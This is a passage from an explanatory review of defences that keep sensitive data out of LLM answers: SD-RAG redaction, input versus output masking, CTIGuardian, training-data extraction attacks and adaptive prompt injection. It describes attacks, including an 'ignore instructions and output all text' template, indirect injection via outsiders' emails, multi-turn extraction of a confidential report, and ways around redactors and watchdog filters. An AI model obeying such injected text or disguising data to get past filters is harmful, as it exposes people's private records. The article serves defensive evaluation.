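2. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the relevant passages and collects the rules attached to them. It ranks these rules and keeps those near the top.
3. A language model receives the passages and the rules, but not the question, and removes whatever the rules cover.
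4. The answering model receives the redacted passages with the question and writes the reply.

The redactor can work in two ways. In extraction, it lists the sensitive stretches of text and ordinary code replaces them with placeholders. In rephrasing, it rewrites the passage to follow the rules while keeping the general meaning. SD-RAG redacts only when a question arrives, because the rules may change and some apply only when certain passages appear together.

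The design follows a principle that would improve many other applications. If a model's output goes straight to an untrusted person, its prompt should not contain both unfiltered data and that person's unfiltered text. A stranger who persuades the bank's assistant to reveal everything in its context still won't get Joan Price's card number, in plain text or encoded, if the redactor has removed it.

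### What SD-RAG takes for granted

Al Masoud and colleagues assume that the documents contain no hostile instructions, which they consider realistic for a small organisation where only trusted members can add documents. This assumption excludes indirect prompt injection, including the attacks on Copilot and Agentforce that began with an outsider's email or web form. The redactor reads the original text, so hidden instructions could make it ignore the rules. The bank could therefore use SD-RAG on records that its own staff wrote, but it would not be safe on customers' letters.

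The protection also depends on complete redaction. A value gets through if its rule is attached to the wrong passages, if the rule ranks too low, or if the redactor overlooks the value. Al Masoud and colleagues compared five ways of ranking 120 rules for a collection of 639 passages, and every method lost fewer relevant rules when more rules were kept. The most accurate method gave extra weight to passages that resembled the user's question, so an attacker might word a question to push the rule about card numbers below the cut-off. An operator with only a few rules could avoid this by applying all of them every time.

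Even when redaction is complete, users may be able to infer what was hidden, because the search runs on the original text. The paper describes a hypothetical police database with a rule to hide the names of people who committed minor offences. Someone asks what offence John Doe committed, and the system replies that a man did not pay for parking. If the questioner knows that the database contains only one John Doe, they can infer that he is the man in the reply.

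### How well SD-RAG worked

The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 20 short articles containing sensitive details, along with questions that a model could answer without revealing those details, and checked the material by hand. Their attack was a single handwritten template telling the model to ignore its instructions and output all the text it had received. The baseline put the rules, the original text and the question in one prompt and relied on the model to obey the rules.

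The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that a reply obeyed, judged by whether certain telltale words appeared in it. The completeness score measures how closely the reply matched the harmless facts in an ideal answer. These are averages for two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B:

| Method | Privacy, no attack | Privacy, under attack | Completeness, no attack | Completeness, under attack |
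|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| SD-RAG, rephrasing | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| SD-RAG, extraction | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Under attack, extraction scored nearly four times as high as the baseline for privacy. But the replies still broke 22% of the relevant rules, and 17% without an attack, so the redaction was far from complete. The attack raised the rate because it made the model copy out all the text it had, including every value the redactor had missed, while an ordinary answer repeats only some of that text. A stronger redactor would probably miss less, judging by the police-report study described earlier.

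The loss of usefulness is hard to judge from these scores. Replies under attack abandoned the question and still scored 0.58 for completeness, so most of the scale is unused. On such a narrow range, the drop from 0.69 to 0.60 could be serious.

### The same mask before and after the model

SD-RAG's baseline had no output mask, so the experiment does not show whether masking works better before or after the model. Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, compared the two positions directly. They used 800 news articles, Enron emails and human rights judgments. GPT-4o-mini summarised each document and, as a separate task, listed the private details in it. Presidio deleted the sensitive values it found, either from the documents or from the finished answers. Another model call then scored the leakage from 0 to 100:

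| Documents | Leakage, masked before | Leakage, masked after | Wording kept, masked before | Wording kept, masked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 8 | 23 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Enron emails | 31 | 38 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Court judgments | 40 | 57 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

In all three collections, masking the documents before the model read them leaked less than masking its answers. One possible reason is that the answers were lists of private details, and detectors do worse when a value has little text around it.

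The scores for wording exaggerate how much masking early degrades the summary, because they measure overlap with the summary of the original document. Masking afterwards only edits that summary, while masking beforehand makes the model write a new one. When Bodea and colleagues compared meaning instead of wording, masking before and after scored the same on the news articles and differed by no more than 0.05 on the rest.

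The advantage of masking early also depends on the kind of mask. When the team replaced values with invented ones, masking the answers leaked less than masking early did in all three collections.

None of these tests included an attacker. Masking after the model writes is riskier when there is one, because the attacker can have the model disguise what it has read. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) argues that filtering cannot fully remove the risk once original documents enter the model's context. It recommends protecting documents before the application indexes them, since an outside service often does the indexing.

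### CTIGuardian: when the data is in the model

Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and the model may memorise parts of them. *CTIGuardian* considers a group of organisations that pool their reports on cyberattacks to fine-tune a shared model. An insider at one organisation might then get the model to reveal another's internal network addresses or which of its software is out of date.

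The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on two sets of public security reports, APTQA with 5,093 records and CTI-MITRE with 12,945. They simulated an attacker who had copies of the training records with the sensitive parts removed and gave the models fragments of this text to continue. Depending on the type of data, the models reproduced between 12% and 22% of the sensitive items in their training sets.

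CTIGuardian puts a classifier in front of the fine-tuned model and a redactor behind it. A second language model does both jobs, guided by a few examples in its prompt. The researchers tried GPT-4o mini and Mistral-7B in this role.

The classifier blocks requests for sensitive data, including disguised requests and fragments meant to make the model complete an address. To test it, the researchers labelled 1,000 prompts from each dataset by hand. GPT-4o mini missed 10.4% of the harmful prompts for APTQA and 4.3% for CTI-MITRE. It wrongly blocked 1.6% of the harmless prompts for APTQA and 10.0% for CTI-MITRE. Mistral did worse on all four measures.

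Even a perfect prompt classifier would have missed some leaks, because harmless prompts also drew out sensitive data. For example, when given an unfinished sentence about a flaw in Adobe's software, the model wrote a passage that ended with parts of attackers' network addresses. The prompt contained no request for an address, so a classifier would be right to label it harmless, and the leak could be detected only in the output.

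The redactor therefore checks every reply and rewrites it without the sensitive values. A sentence that gives a server's address and says it is reachable through the internal network keeps only the second part. With GPT-4o mini in both roles, the full system reduced leakage as follows:

| Type of data | APTQA, before | APTQA, after | CTI-MITRE, before | CTI-MITRE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.5% | 0% | 12.2% | 0% |
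| Email addresses | 13.6% | 0% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 0% | 21.9% | 1.4% |
| Port numbers | 19.2% | 1.9% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Software versions | 19.4% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 5.4% |

Leakage of port numbers and software versions is the hardest to interpret. Port 80, the standard port for web traffic, appears in many of the records, and a model could easily write it without having memorised any of them. Some of the leakage in those rows may therefore reveal nothing about anyone.

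### What the redactor does to the answers

The baseline, Presidio with extra patterns for ports, versions and common ways of disguising addresses, leaked more than CTIGuardian in every category. It handled standard addresses well but missed some that were written with unusual brackets or split into parts, as security reports do to prevent accidental clicks on dangerous links.

Presidio's output stayed closer in meaning to the original text, with a similarity of 99.9% on one dataset and 99.6% on the other, against 97.6% and 96.1% for CTIGuardian with GPT-4o mini. But a redactor that changed nothing would score 100%, so Presidio's higher score is partly due to sensitive data it missed. The measure also doesn't test whether an analyst could still use the answer.

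One of the examples used to teach CTIGuardian how to redact suggests that redaction sometimes removes details an analyst needs. The original sentence says which versions of an Adobe program have a critical flaw. The redacted one says only that Adobe software versions have a critical flaw, which could alarm a company whose version is safe. The researchers prefer smooth rewriting to placeholders because placeholders reveal to an attacker what kind of data is missing, but placeholders also show honest readers that something has been removed. The researchers acknowledge that their system may remove too much.

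The two checks took 2.3 seconds per query with GPT-4o mini. Using it also means sending unredacted replies to OpenAI, which a company worried about its provider might not accept. Mistral can run on the company's own machines, but it left up to 10.8% of software versions exposed.

### Reading a value that the model never writes

The measured leakage may be too low, even without the redactor, because the researchers counted only exact matches and generated text by sampling from the model's 40 most likely next tokens. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, found that this common method misses some leakage. They fine-tuned models on small sets of medical and legal conversations containing invented personal data. Their attack starts with a person's name and perhaps a few facts, such as symptoms,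 and collects plausible values for a missing detail, such as date of birth. It then ranks each value by how much more likely it is, according to the model, after a description of that person than after a general phrase. This keeps common dates and places from ranking high merely because they are common.

The attack uses the model's probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write the date in a reply. CTIGuardian also assumes the attacker can see these probabilities, but its redactor edits only finished text. An operator who relies on such a redactor must therefore hide the probabilities from users.

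A defence can instead change the model's output probabilities. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) combines models so that text which only one of them has memorised becomes unlikely. Suppose one model has memorised Joan Price's card number and gives the correct next digit a probability of 91% and each of the other nine digits 1%. Another model was not trained on the number and gives every digit 10%.

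A simple method takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each digit and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which still gives the correct digit 53%. Segal and colleagues first divide each probability by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities over all the digits, which lowers the correct digit's share to 15%. They also undo most of the changes that fine-tuning made to the probabilities, keeping only the most influential ones.

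They prove a limit on what an attacker can learn, under stated assumptions. In their tests, they found no loss of usefulness. They also tried attacks adapted to methods of this kind. The method requires control over how the model chooses each token.

### A watchdog for company assistants

Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, tested an output filter on a simulated office assistant. The attacker asked harmless-looking questions and, in one case, reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. The filter, a "watchdog" model, flagged 88% of the tokens that the user had no right to see. If tokens are roughly words, about 60 words of such a report would still get through.

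The 88% figure is weak evidence. The paper gives it in the introduction without saying how many replies the team tested or how often the watchdog flagged harmless text. A later section describes a classifier that replaces whole replies with a refusal but let some cleverly phrased outputs through. The paper doesn't make clear whether this classifier is the watchdog. The paper's attacks also include yes-or-no questions, whose answers would give the watchdog little to flag.

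Balashov and colleagues report that their combined defences prevented the complete theft of a secret in over 95% of attempts. By that measure, an attacker who obtained half of the secret would have failed.

### Choosing a side

These studies support removing a value before the model reads it if the task can do without it. Output masking is for values that the task needs and for data already in the model's weights. For the bank, that means keeping Joan Price's card number out of the context and controlling who receives a reply that contains her balance.

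The bank can apply the same rule earlier, when it fine-tunes a model. To teach the model the style of its letters, for example, it can first remove the customers' details from them. *CTIGuardian* argues that automatic cleaning misses sensitive data, particularly in security reports. That is a good reason to mask the model's output as well as clean the training data. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) describes other options, such as adding noise during training or removing the parts of the network that store private data.

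*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, proposes a stricter rule. A company should only give a model training data or documents that everyone involved in the conversation is allowed to see. Microsoft uses this approach in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data. The rule removes the need to recognise sensitive values, but a shared model can learn only from what all its users are allowed to read. It also doesn't stop an outsider's hidden instructions from making the model send out data that an employee is allowed to see.

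### Neither system faced an adaptive attacker

SD-RAG was tested against one fixed attack template. CTIGuardian's simulated attacker did not know about the redactor and never tried to get around it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how either system would hold up against an attacker who studies it.

Attacks can succeed much more often when they adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested published defences for agents with fixed attacks and with attacks that changed in response to failure. On one small model, adaptation raised the average success rate of the strongest attack from 21.7% to 41.8%. Some defences that had done well against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adapted ones. None of these defences were masks, so the figures don't directly apply to masking.

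The number of rounds also matters. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, the prompt defence that lasted longest had a worst leak score of only 0.05 after 25 rounds, but 0.95 by round 277.

Even an attempt at an adaptive test can make a defence look stronger than it is. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, describes an automated attack that found nothing to improve on in most cases. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

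An untested claim is more credible when the design itself limits what an attacker can do. Once SD-RAG has removed a value, no rewording of the question can make the answering model reveal it. Researchers still need to test whether an attacker can influence the choice of rules, and how much sensitive data the redactor misses.

CTIGuardian has no such limit, because the fine-tuned model still holds the data and can write it in a form that the redactor doesn't recognise. The redactor is also a language model, and the attacker can influence the text it reads, so that text could contain instructions for it. Llama-2-7B may be too weak to disguise data reliably, as the much larger Llama-2 often was in the SaTML contest, but current models are far better at it. If the bank fine-tuned a current model on customers' letters, it would need to test the redactor against disguised output before letting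 strangers use the model.
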